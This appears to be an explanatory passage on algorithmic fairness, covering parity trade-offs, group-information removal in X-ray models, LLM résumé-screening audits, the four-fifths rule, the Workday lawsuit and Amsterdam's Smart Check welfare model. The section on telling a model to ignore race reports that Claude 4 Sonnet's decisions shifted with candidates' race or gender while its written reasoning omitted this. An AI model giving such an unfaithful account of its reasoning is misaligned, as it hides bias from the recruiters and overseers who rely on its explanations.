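Demographic parity has a price when base rates differ. Let p(a) be the base rate in group *a*, q(a) the share of the group that the model flags, and e(a) the share of the whole group that it gets wrong, whether by missing people or by flagging them wrongly. The people flagged are those with the outcome, minus those missed, plus those wrongly flagged:

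q(a) = p(a) − share missed + share wrongly flagged.

The distance between q(a) and p(a) is therefore the difference between the two kinds of error, which can't be larger than their sum, e(a). The same holds for group *b*. Under demographic parity both groups have the same flagged share, q, so

e(a) + e(b) ≥ |p(a) − q| + |q − p(b)| ≥ |p(a) − p(b)|.

The last step uses the fact that going from p(a) to p(b) by way of q can't be shorter than going directly. The two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove this in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* and point out that at least one group must have an error rate of at least half that difference. The bound doesn't determine which group has the higher error rate.

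The loan applicants from earlier, with base rates of 50% and 30%, illustrate this. If a bank that could predict perfectly had to refuse 40% of each group, it would lend to 10 people in group *a* who would default and refuse 10 in group *b* who would repay. The two groups' error rates add up to 20%, which equals the difference in base rates. Equalized odds also fails, because the false negative rate is 20% in group *a* and zero in group *b*, while the false positive rate is zero in group *a* and 14% in group *b*.

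A developer might hope to have both kinds of independence at once. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that this would make the representation useless. Let f₁ be the distribution of Z among people with the outcome and f₀ the distribution among people without it. Under independence within outcomes, both are the same in each group. The overall distribution in group *a* is then p(a) · f₁ + [1 − p(a)] · f₀, and likewise for group *b*. Overall independence requires these two mixtures to be equal, and subtracting one from the other gives

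[p(a) − p(b)] · (f₁ − f₀) = 0.

If the base rates differ, f₁ must equal f₀, so Z looks the same for the sick and the healthy.

Partial removal is less drastic. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that, for a yes-or-no decision in either group,

share of the sick flagged − share of the healthy flagged ≤ (parity gap + odds gap) / |p(a) − p(b)|.

The parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of patients flagged, and the odds gap is the larger of their differences in true positive rate and false positive rate. Suppose a model flags 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones in one group. If the base rates (the share of patients in each group who are sick) differ by 10 percentage points, the two gaps must add up to at least 6 points, and a 30-point difference raises that minimum to 18.

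### Removal in seven prediction tasks

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of independence on five sets of tabular data and two X-ray tasks. The tabular tasks were to predict high income in the Adult census data, high-level occupations in a Dutch census, violent crime in American communities, credit default in Taiwan and reoffending in the COMPAS data. The X-ray tasks were to detect fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart. They compared men and women, except in the COMPAS data, where they compared Black and white defendants, and in the crime data, where they compared communities with larger and smaller Black populations. They did not test the removal of race in either X-ray task.

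For the main results, the researchers widened the difference in base rates by deleting half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. In the Adult dataset, this lowered the share of women with high incomes from 11% to 6%, compared with 31% of men. They removed group information with fair normalizing flows, a distribution-matching method, and checked the result with several kinds of probe. In the table, "ordinary" means a model from which no group information was removed, and the equalized-odds gap measures the difference between the groups' error rates in percentage points.

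| Task | AUC, ordinary | AUC, overall independence | AUC, independence within outcomes | Gap, ordinary | Gap, overall independence | Gap, independence within outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 89% | 79% | 86% | 28 | 40 | 8 |
| Dutch occupations | 90% | 71% | 89% | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| Community crime | 85% | 67% | 85% | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Taiwan credit | 75% | 68% | 75% | 8 | 14 | 1 |
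| COMPAS | 71% | 64% | 69% | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 84% | 83% | 83% | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Enlarged heart | 85% | 84% | 84% | 9 | 5 | 1 |

These studies use the name AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people. In Adult, the model's AUC fell from 89% to 79% under overall independence, and the equalized-odds gap grew from 28 to 40 points. The best probe's AUC for sex fell from 93% to 58%, so nearly all the information about sex had been removed. The model now overestimated women's chance of a high income by 12 points on average and underestimated men's by 11.

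However, the Adult gap depends on the cut-off. Parikh and colleagues used about 17%, the cut-off that best separated high earners from others. With a cut-off of 50%, overall independence reduced the gap from 39 points to 6, but this was no achievement, because the model then predicted a high income for very few people of either sex.

Removal did much less harm to the X-ray models. They lost about one point of AUC, and their error rates became more equal, but their calibration got worse. For fluid in the lungs, overall independence made women's scores 7 points too high on average and men's 3 points too low, while the ordinary model was off by about one point at most. A doctor who used one cut-off for everyone would then treat women at a lower real risk than men.

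Independence within outcomes looks better throughout the table except in the crime data, where one group had fewer than 80 test cases. But the results for individual training runs in the paper's appendix differ from the averages. For the Adult data, the gaps are 41 to 48 points instead of 8, and the gaps for the Dutch, Taiwanese and COMPAS data are also larger. The X-ray results are therefore better evidence for this method than the tabular ones.

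Independence within outcomes has another advantage when a model moves to a new hospital. If the disease is more common among women there but looks the same on an X-ray, the distribution of Z among sick women does not change, so equalized odds still holds. Overall independence no longer holds, because the mix of sick and healthy women has changed. Neither is guaranteed if the new hospital's scanners make the images look different.

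The method can also hide real medical differences. If women with a disease tend to have more severe cases than men, giving sick women and sick men the same distribution of representations may give a severe case in a woman the same representation as a milder one in a man. Parikh and colleagues add that overall independence can require a model to treat similar patients differently according to their group. Removing every trace of group can therefore produce the disparate treatment it was supposed to prevent.

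### Why earlier attempts seemed to work

These results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues and other studies that found benefits from reducing group information. For example, *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the training images made X-ray models fairer and made race harder to detect. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* shows that the danger these studies address is real. It found that a leading X-ray model encoded far more about patients' demographics than radiologists could see, and that it missed disease more often in Black, female and younger patients.

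Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier methods helped because they did not fully remove the information. When they tried adversarial training on their own X-ray tasks, probes could still predict sex with an AUC of about 95%, compared with 98% for the ordinary models, yet the equalized-odds gaps were only 3 to 4 points. On this view, the adversary mildly discourages the network from using group more than the task requires.

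Other methods had similar problems. In a comparison of 51 settings for detecting fluid in the lungs, each run once, some settings left sex readable at over 90%. One method, Obliviator, brought the probe down to chance, but the AUC for detecting fluid fell from 84% to about 75%. A model that gave every patient the same score also passed the test.

The explanation fits Yang and colleagues' study well, because they used the same kind of adversarial training and measured encoding only with a linear probe, which can miss information that more flexible probes find. But Parikh and colleagues did not test their X-ray models at new hospitals, so their results do not overturn Yang and colleagues' finding that models with less readable group information were fairer there, even if those models still encoded some of that information.

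Their own results also support partial removal. With overall independence at about half strength, the equalized-odds gap fell from 10 points to 2 for fluid in the lungs and from 9 points to 1 for an enlarged heart. At nearly full strength, both gaps were 5 points. Parikh and colleagues recommend keeping only as much group information as accurate and fair prediction needs. No formula gives that amount in advance, so developers have to try several strengths and compare error rates and calibration for each group.

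That comparison requires knowing which group each patient belongs to. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that image collections include patients' self-reported race whenever possible. Only two of the six X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used included it.

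## Hiring with names and gender removed

A résumé with the name removed can still reveal a lot about the applicant through clubs, colleges and choice of words. Amazon ran into this problem with a recruiting model it started building in 2014 and later abandoned.

### Amazon's recruiting model

Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five people who knew the project and spoke anonymously. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, to rate applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men, and considered some 50,000 terms. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, such as programming, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and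 "captured". They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

By 2015 Amazon knew that its ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Engineers edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but that left tens of thousands of others, any of which could serve as a proxy for gender, as an address can for race in lending. A list of forbidden words would not have solved this, because nobody would think to include "executed", and the word may even describe something an employer wants.

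Dastin does not report what outcome the models learned to predict. If they predicted whom Amazon had hired, the problem may have been label bias, because recruiters' past preferences would have counted as evidence of merit. If the models instead gave higher scores to any résumé that resembled earlier ones, they would have given women lower scores even if the recruiters had been fair.

Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of gender bias and partly because the models often recommended unqualified people and their results were close to random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

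### Anonymous résumés in France and Sweden

Employers tried removing names long before they used software to read résumés. France passed a law in 2006 that required anonymous applications, but never put it into force. In 2009 the government set up a voluntary trial with Pôle emploi, the public employment service. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluates that trial.

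Pôle emploi invited firms with more than 50 employees that had asked it to preselect candidates, and 1,005 of them (62%) agreed to take part. For each vacancy, an agent picked out candidates with the required skills, and random assignment determined whether the firm received ordinary résumés or ones from which the agent had removed the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children. J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV anonymes, en France* reports results for 598 vacancies and 1,268 candidates. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* defines minority candidates as those born abroad or to immigrant parents, or living in deprived neighbourhoods. La Croix's *Le CV anonyme serait inefficace pour les personnes issues de l'immigration* (2011) gives their chances of an interview.

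| | Minority candidates | Other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés with names | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8 |
| Anonymous résumés | 1 in 22 | 1 in 6 |

Anonymity shifted interviews from minority candidates to others without changing the average number of interviews. The gap in interview rates grew from 2.4 percentage points to about 13, and the gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points.

Behaghel and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. Firms chose whether to take part, and those that agreed were already more inclined to interview and hire minority candidates than those that refused. When these firms could see who the candidates were, they also gave less weight to career gaps and other bad signs on minority candidates' résumés, perhaps because they knew such candidates face worse conditions in the job market. Without names, they could no longer make that allowance.

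Suppose, for example, that a year out of work lowers an employer's rating by 20 points for a majority candidate but by only 5 for a minority candidate. If 80% of the candidates with such a gap are from the majority, an employer who can't tell them apart will deduct the average,

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points.

The minority candidate loses another 12 points and the majority candidate gains 3. This fits the second column of the table, where the other candidates did better when résumés were anonymous. Women in Broward County were similarly worse off under a score that ignored sex.

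Parts of the local administration in Gothenburg, Sweden, used anonymous applications between 2004 and 2006, and Åslund and Nordström Skans compared the change in interview rates there with the change elsewhere. *Anonymous job applications in Europe* reports that the chance of an interview rose for women and for applicants of non-Western origin. Women also received more job offers, but migrants did not. One possible reason is that employers learn who the candidates are at the interview. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* warns that anonymity may only postpone discrimination until then.

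The French trial has the stronger method because it made vacancies anonymous at random, whereas in Gothenburg something else could have changed at the same time. But the two results are compatible, because hiding a name helps applicants when employers would have held it against them and hurts them when employers would have made allowances for it. The French trial therefore provides little evidence about the 38% of firms that refused to join, where compulsory anonymity might have helped.

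### Swapping the name and nothing else

Many employers now use large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read applications. Auditors test these models with a method that economists developed for human recruiters. They submit two résumés that are identical except for the name or stated group. In the best-known early experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

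The test is a direct check for disparate treatment. Over N pairs, the usual summary is

gap = (b − c) / N,

where b is the number of pairs in which only the White candidate gets a yes, and c the number in which only the Black candidate does. The subtraction can hide a lot. If a model turns down 500 people because of a Black-sounding name and another 500 because of a White-sounding one, the gap is zero, although the name decided the outcome for a thousand people.

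A paired test can't check calibration or error rates, because invented candidates never do the job and so have no outcomes. It also doesn't show whether the model judges candidates well, since a model that accepts everyone would pass. This is a practical concern because *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that changing a candidate's required qualifications affected scores in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, but affected yes-or-no decisions in only 15.

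### Audits that disagree

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest recent audit to use yes-or-no decisions. They used real advertisements for entry-level jobs and asked models whether to call the candidate. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs each for race, and used 48,048 pairs and 13 models for gender. The table shows five of the models. Positive numbers mean the model favoured White or male candidates, and negative numbers mean it favoured Black or female ones.

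| Model | White minus Black, percentage points | Men minus women, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by more than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. No later model significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers first overcorrected for bias and then got better at removing it.

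Names affected some answers even though the average gaps were small. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two candidates in 5.8% of pairs, and among the later models that share ranged from 2.3% to 15.2%. Some of these answers would probably also have changed between two White names, so the differences reflect sensitivity to names in general as well as to race. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. The name hardly affected the facts in a summary but slightly changed the wording of the praise and criticism, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, these changes made decisions less stable without consistently hurting one group, so an audit of average gaps could easily miss the effect.

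In an experiment described in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), Jiafu An and three colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. All five favoured women, and most scored Black men below equally qualified White men. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, Black women scored 0.38 points above White men and Black men 0.30 points below them. If an employer took everyone with at least 80 points, Black men's chances would fall by 1.4 percentage points and Black women's would rise by 1.7. An audit of race alone would mostly miss this, because the two effects nearly cancel out. The same model favoured women when An's team asked for a score, but men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no.

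Other results also point in opposite directions. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and they too suspect that the cause is the training developers add to correct bias. In the study Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, three models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time, according to the University of Washington. These percentages count how often one group came out ahead, not by how much. The researchers used the models to search for résumés matching a job description instead of asking them for a judgement, which may explain the different direction.

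Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question accounts for such conflicts. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings of four candidates. The tasks covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any difference in race, and possibly more.

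Qwen3.5-397B appears in both this audit and the one by Gao and colleagues, where it favoured Black names by one point. A gap of that size in one of five models would move the average by only 0.2 points, too little for Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no test to detect. So the newest models look close to neutral on average in simple tests, but a particular model may not be.

When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They ranked applications equal just as consistently when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that the rankings concealed a preference. The ties also don't show how the models rank real applicants, who are never identical, so the researchers relied on rankings in which the candidates'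 qualifications also varied.

The choice of audit matters even when everyone agrees that some bias exists. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten audit methods on ten leading models and found that the methods mostly disagreed about which models were most biased. An employer that picks a supplier because of one good audit result might have picked a different supplier if it had used another audit.

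### What a résumé still reveals

Without names, auditors can't compare résumés that differ only in the name, so they vary other details. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. One version might mention Mandarin and a robotics club, and another Tamil and classical Indian dance. The 18 models they tested could identify both ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. They inferred ethnicity from languages, and gender from activities and hobbies.

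The models also chose résumés with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men most often, and generally chose those with details typical of Malay and Indian women least often. When each résumé competed with a version that left out the added details, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. Tan and colleagues admit that a detail such as a robotics club may reflect a person's skills. But when they changed only the language, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tried, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

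An employer could delete the languages too. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested this with 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. Nine models still identified the candidate's background 76% of the time from descriptions of community work and interests. They were always right when the clues were explicit. With faint clues, the best model was right 69% of the time and the worst 9%. Yet the models' scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. As with the X-ray networks, a model can encode group membership without making much use of it.

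Chen and Xiao's result suggests caution about head-to-head comparisons in which one résumé has an extra section, because models tend to pick the fuller résumé whatever the section contains. But it doesn't refute the Singapore result, since the two studies used different models, countries and clues.

Wording alone can reveal gender, even when a résumé lists no clubs or languages. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés that language models had written for men and women. Gender was still easy to predict after the researchers had removed personal details and made the language gender-neutral, because a few neutral words, such as *Fachkraft* (skilled worker), appeared more often for one sex. Ethnicity was much harder to predict. Human recruiters may also respond to such signals. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence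 that women who use less feminine language in cover letters are less likely to get jobs in male-dominated fields.

Dialect is harder still to remove, because it affects every sentence. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. It also describes a test with 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group, such as a name or a direct statement, changed the models' answers differently, sometimes in opposite directions. A model that treats people with Black-sounding names fairly may therefore still penalise someone for writing in African American English.

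### Telling a model to ignore race and gender

An instruction not to discriminate is the easiest remedy, and it works in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With short, plain prompts, the gaps almost disappeared. The researchers then kept the same instructions but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose to between 6 and 9 points.

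Asking these three models to reason step by step before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates and women. Deleting the phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but neither appeared in the model's written reasoning, so a recruiter who read it would not have noticed the bias. Tan and colleagues found that asking for an explanation did not reliably reduce bias and on average slightly increased it.

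College affiliations had the same effect as names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly White one, such as Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Editing the models' internal representations of race and gender, a simpler method related to those used on X-ray networks, kept the gaps below 2.5 points.

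Developers have since replaced these models, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear gaps in newer ones. But they used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks had also found almost no gaps with prompts of that kind. Until someone repeats the test with realistic prompts on current models, an employer should test models with its own prompts and job descriptions.

### The four-fifths rule

American employers have long had a simpler check that looks at results, whatever the software did to produce them. An employer divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate:

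impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate.

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer interviews 50% of men, it should interview at least 40% of women. The rule therefore amounts to demographic parity with a tolerance of 20%.

Because the rule uses a ratio, a gap of a given number of percentage points is more likely to fail when few people are selected. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the gap in callbacks was only about 3 percentage points, but White names received 50% more of them, so the ratio was 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, which fails. The largest gap that Karvonen and Marks found, 12 points, would pass if the favoured group had an interview rate of at least 60%. In the French experiment, the ratio was 0.8 for résumés with names, which just passes, and 0.27 for anonymous ones, which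 fails. An employer that removed names to treat everyone alike could therefore create the kind of disparity that the rule is meant to catch.

A badly designed audit can also produce a failing ratio when there is no real disparity. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between equally qualified candidates and forbade ties, the ratio between minority and Anglo candidates was 0.39. The models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first or had more in it, and the disparity disappeared once ties were allowed.

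The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It is a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserve attention and does not define discrimination. Smaller differences can still count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they involve very few people.

These guidelines may soon be withdrawn. The Justice Department called them unconstitutional in June 2026, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, then drafted a proposal to rescind them. In October the White House was reviewing the proposal, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Applicants could still bring disparate impact claims after a withdrawal, because Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, but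 employers would lose an agreed way of checking whether they are at risk of such claims.

Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and type of job. The agency argues that it doesn't need the data to enforce the law and that collecting it may encourage discrimination. The reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they can't show selection rates, but they can help identify where to look for discrimination.

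Some states and cities, by contrast, are regulating the use of AI in hiring. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and since October 2026 Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main court test of disparate impact in hiring software is Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his allegation that Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed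 applicants to join a collective claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 she also kept claims under California law in the case, because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants and allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to reject those classes and to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that the case involves three features that two companies built and trained on different data, and that each customer switches on and sets up for itself. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age collective. A hearing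 on the collective is due on 9 March 2027, according to Mills. If Workday wins, those 15,000 people would have to sue individually.

To stay in the collective, members must show that Workday's software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs must also show that a particular feature led to clearly lower selection rates for a protected group. Workday could then defend the feature as related to the job or, for age claims, as based on a reasonable factor other than age. Name-swap tests would not settle this, because software that gives the same score to résumés that differ only in name could still reject older applicants more often, for instance by marking down long careers or old qualifications. The plaintiffs need selection rates for real applicants, by group and by feature, across employers that may have set up the software differently.

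Workday also calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". That defence would be stronger if recruiters corrected biased advice. In an experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose between job candidates with and without simulated AI recommendations. They showed little bias when choosing alone, but made racially biased choices when the recommendations were racially biased.

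## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, picked out welfare applications that seemed to need investigation. Unlike the plaintiffs in the Workday case, the city had figures by group for its model, and it let journalists examine them. Smart Check did not use nationality or gender, but in early tests it wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than others. After the city corrected the model and tried it on new applicants, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

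Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates algorithms, reported the story with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The main article is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the data analysis is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

### How Smart Check chose applications

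When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, which can delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors, and expected to save €2.4 million a year.

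Amsterdam also had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to build risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff can see what raised a score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigation,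 a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether a case was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this was partly a matter of opinion, so label bias was possible. The records also covered only people already chosen for investigation. More than half of them counted as investigation-worthy, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process.

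### Sharing out wrongful investigations

The city saw a needless investigation as the main harm and wanted to spread that burden evenly. It therefore compared the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. This differs from the false positive rate, which divides by only the people who did nothing wrong:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate).

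The share is easier to calculate than the false positive rate because a city only has to investigate the people it has flagged. For the false positive rate, it must also know how many of the people it didn't flag did nothing wrong.

The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first model. The last two rows follow arithmetically from the others.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 35% | 53% |
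| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 56% | 41% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, but against Dutch applicants by predictive parity, because a larger share of its flags on them were wrong. The city considered predictive parity and rejected it as too narrowly concerned with efficiency.

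Even if the city had equalized the false positive shares by cutting the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, an honest non-Dutch applicant would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an honest Dutch applicant. The non-Dutch group contains proportionally fewer honest people, so the same share of mistakes gives each of them a higher chance of being flagged. Whether false positive rates should be equal is disputed, but anyone who thinks they should be would find the city's standard too lenient.

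### Reweighting the past

In May 2022 the city tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

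The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. This may help explain the model's bias. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker evidence, more of those investigations would have found nothing, and a model trained on the results would have learned to treat people with records typical of Dutch applicants as low-risk.

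To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. In the standard version of this method, from the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders, each record gets the weight

Pr(A = a) · Pr(Y = y) / Pr(A = a, Y = y).

This is how often the combination of group and outcome would occur if the two were unrelated, divided by how often it actually occurs. The following invented example has 1,000 records.

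| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 1.2 | 360 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 100 | 1.6 | 160 |

Before weighting, the base rate is 50% in the Western group and 75% in the non-Western group; afterwards it is 60% in both. The algorithm counts an error on a record with a weight of 1.6 as 1.6 errors, so using an input as a proxy for nationality reduces the total error less than it did before. The model does not take nationality as an input, but the developer needs it to set the weights.

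Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and Dutch and non-Dutch applicants became equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women. The gap grew for full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong. The theorems that followed the COMPAS dispute rule out complete equality on several measures at once, but they don't imply that improving one measure always makes another worse.

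In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured another drawback of reweighting, using 3,000 simulated datasets. The method pushes a model towards demographic parity, even when the developer only wants to even out errors. When the minority had a base rate of 13.5% and the majority 10%, reweighting raised the minority's false negative rate by 6 percentage points. That increase accounted for about three quarters of the apparent improvement in fairness. Overall accuracy barely changed, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the increase.

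Ionescu and colleagues had medicine in mind, where a patient the model misses goes without care. A person whom a welfare model misses avoids an investigation. Reweighting harms people in the group with the lower base rate, because the model then flags more of them. That may be fair if the difference in base rates came from biased caseworkers. If the difference was real, reweighting moves wrongful investigations from one group to another. Amsterdam's records could not show which was true, because they consisted of the caseworkers' choices and judgements.

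### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected Smart Check model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the city had intended, and the Pulitzer Center reports that it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed scrutiny.

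The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more positive account of the model's accuracy. It reports that in the final evaluation, Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists based their account on counts of correct and incorrect flags that the city supplied, which makes it somewhat more convincing. But Lighthouse Reports notes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so any comparison with the caseworkers relies on an earlier period.

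In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Why the correction did not carry over

The high number of flags is the easier problem to explain. A score reflects the base rate in the training data. Suppose that half of the past cases were investigation-worthy but only 7% of new applications are, and that nothing else differs. The odds behind a score of 0.56 then shrink in proportion:

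(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096,

which is a risk of about 9%. A cut-off that seemed to select people who were more likely than not to need investigation would in practice select people with a one in eleven chance of needing it. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

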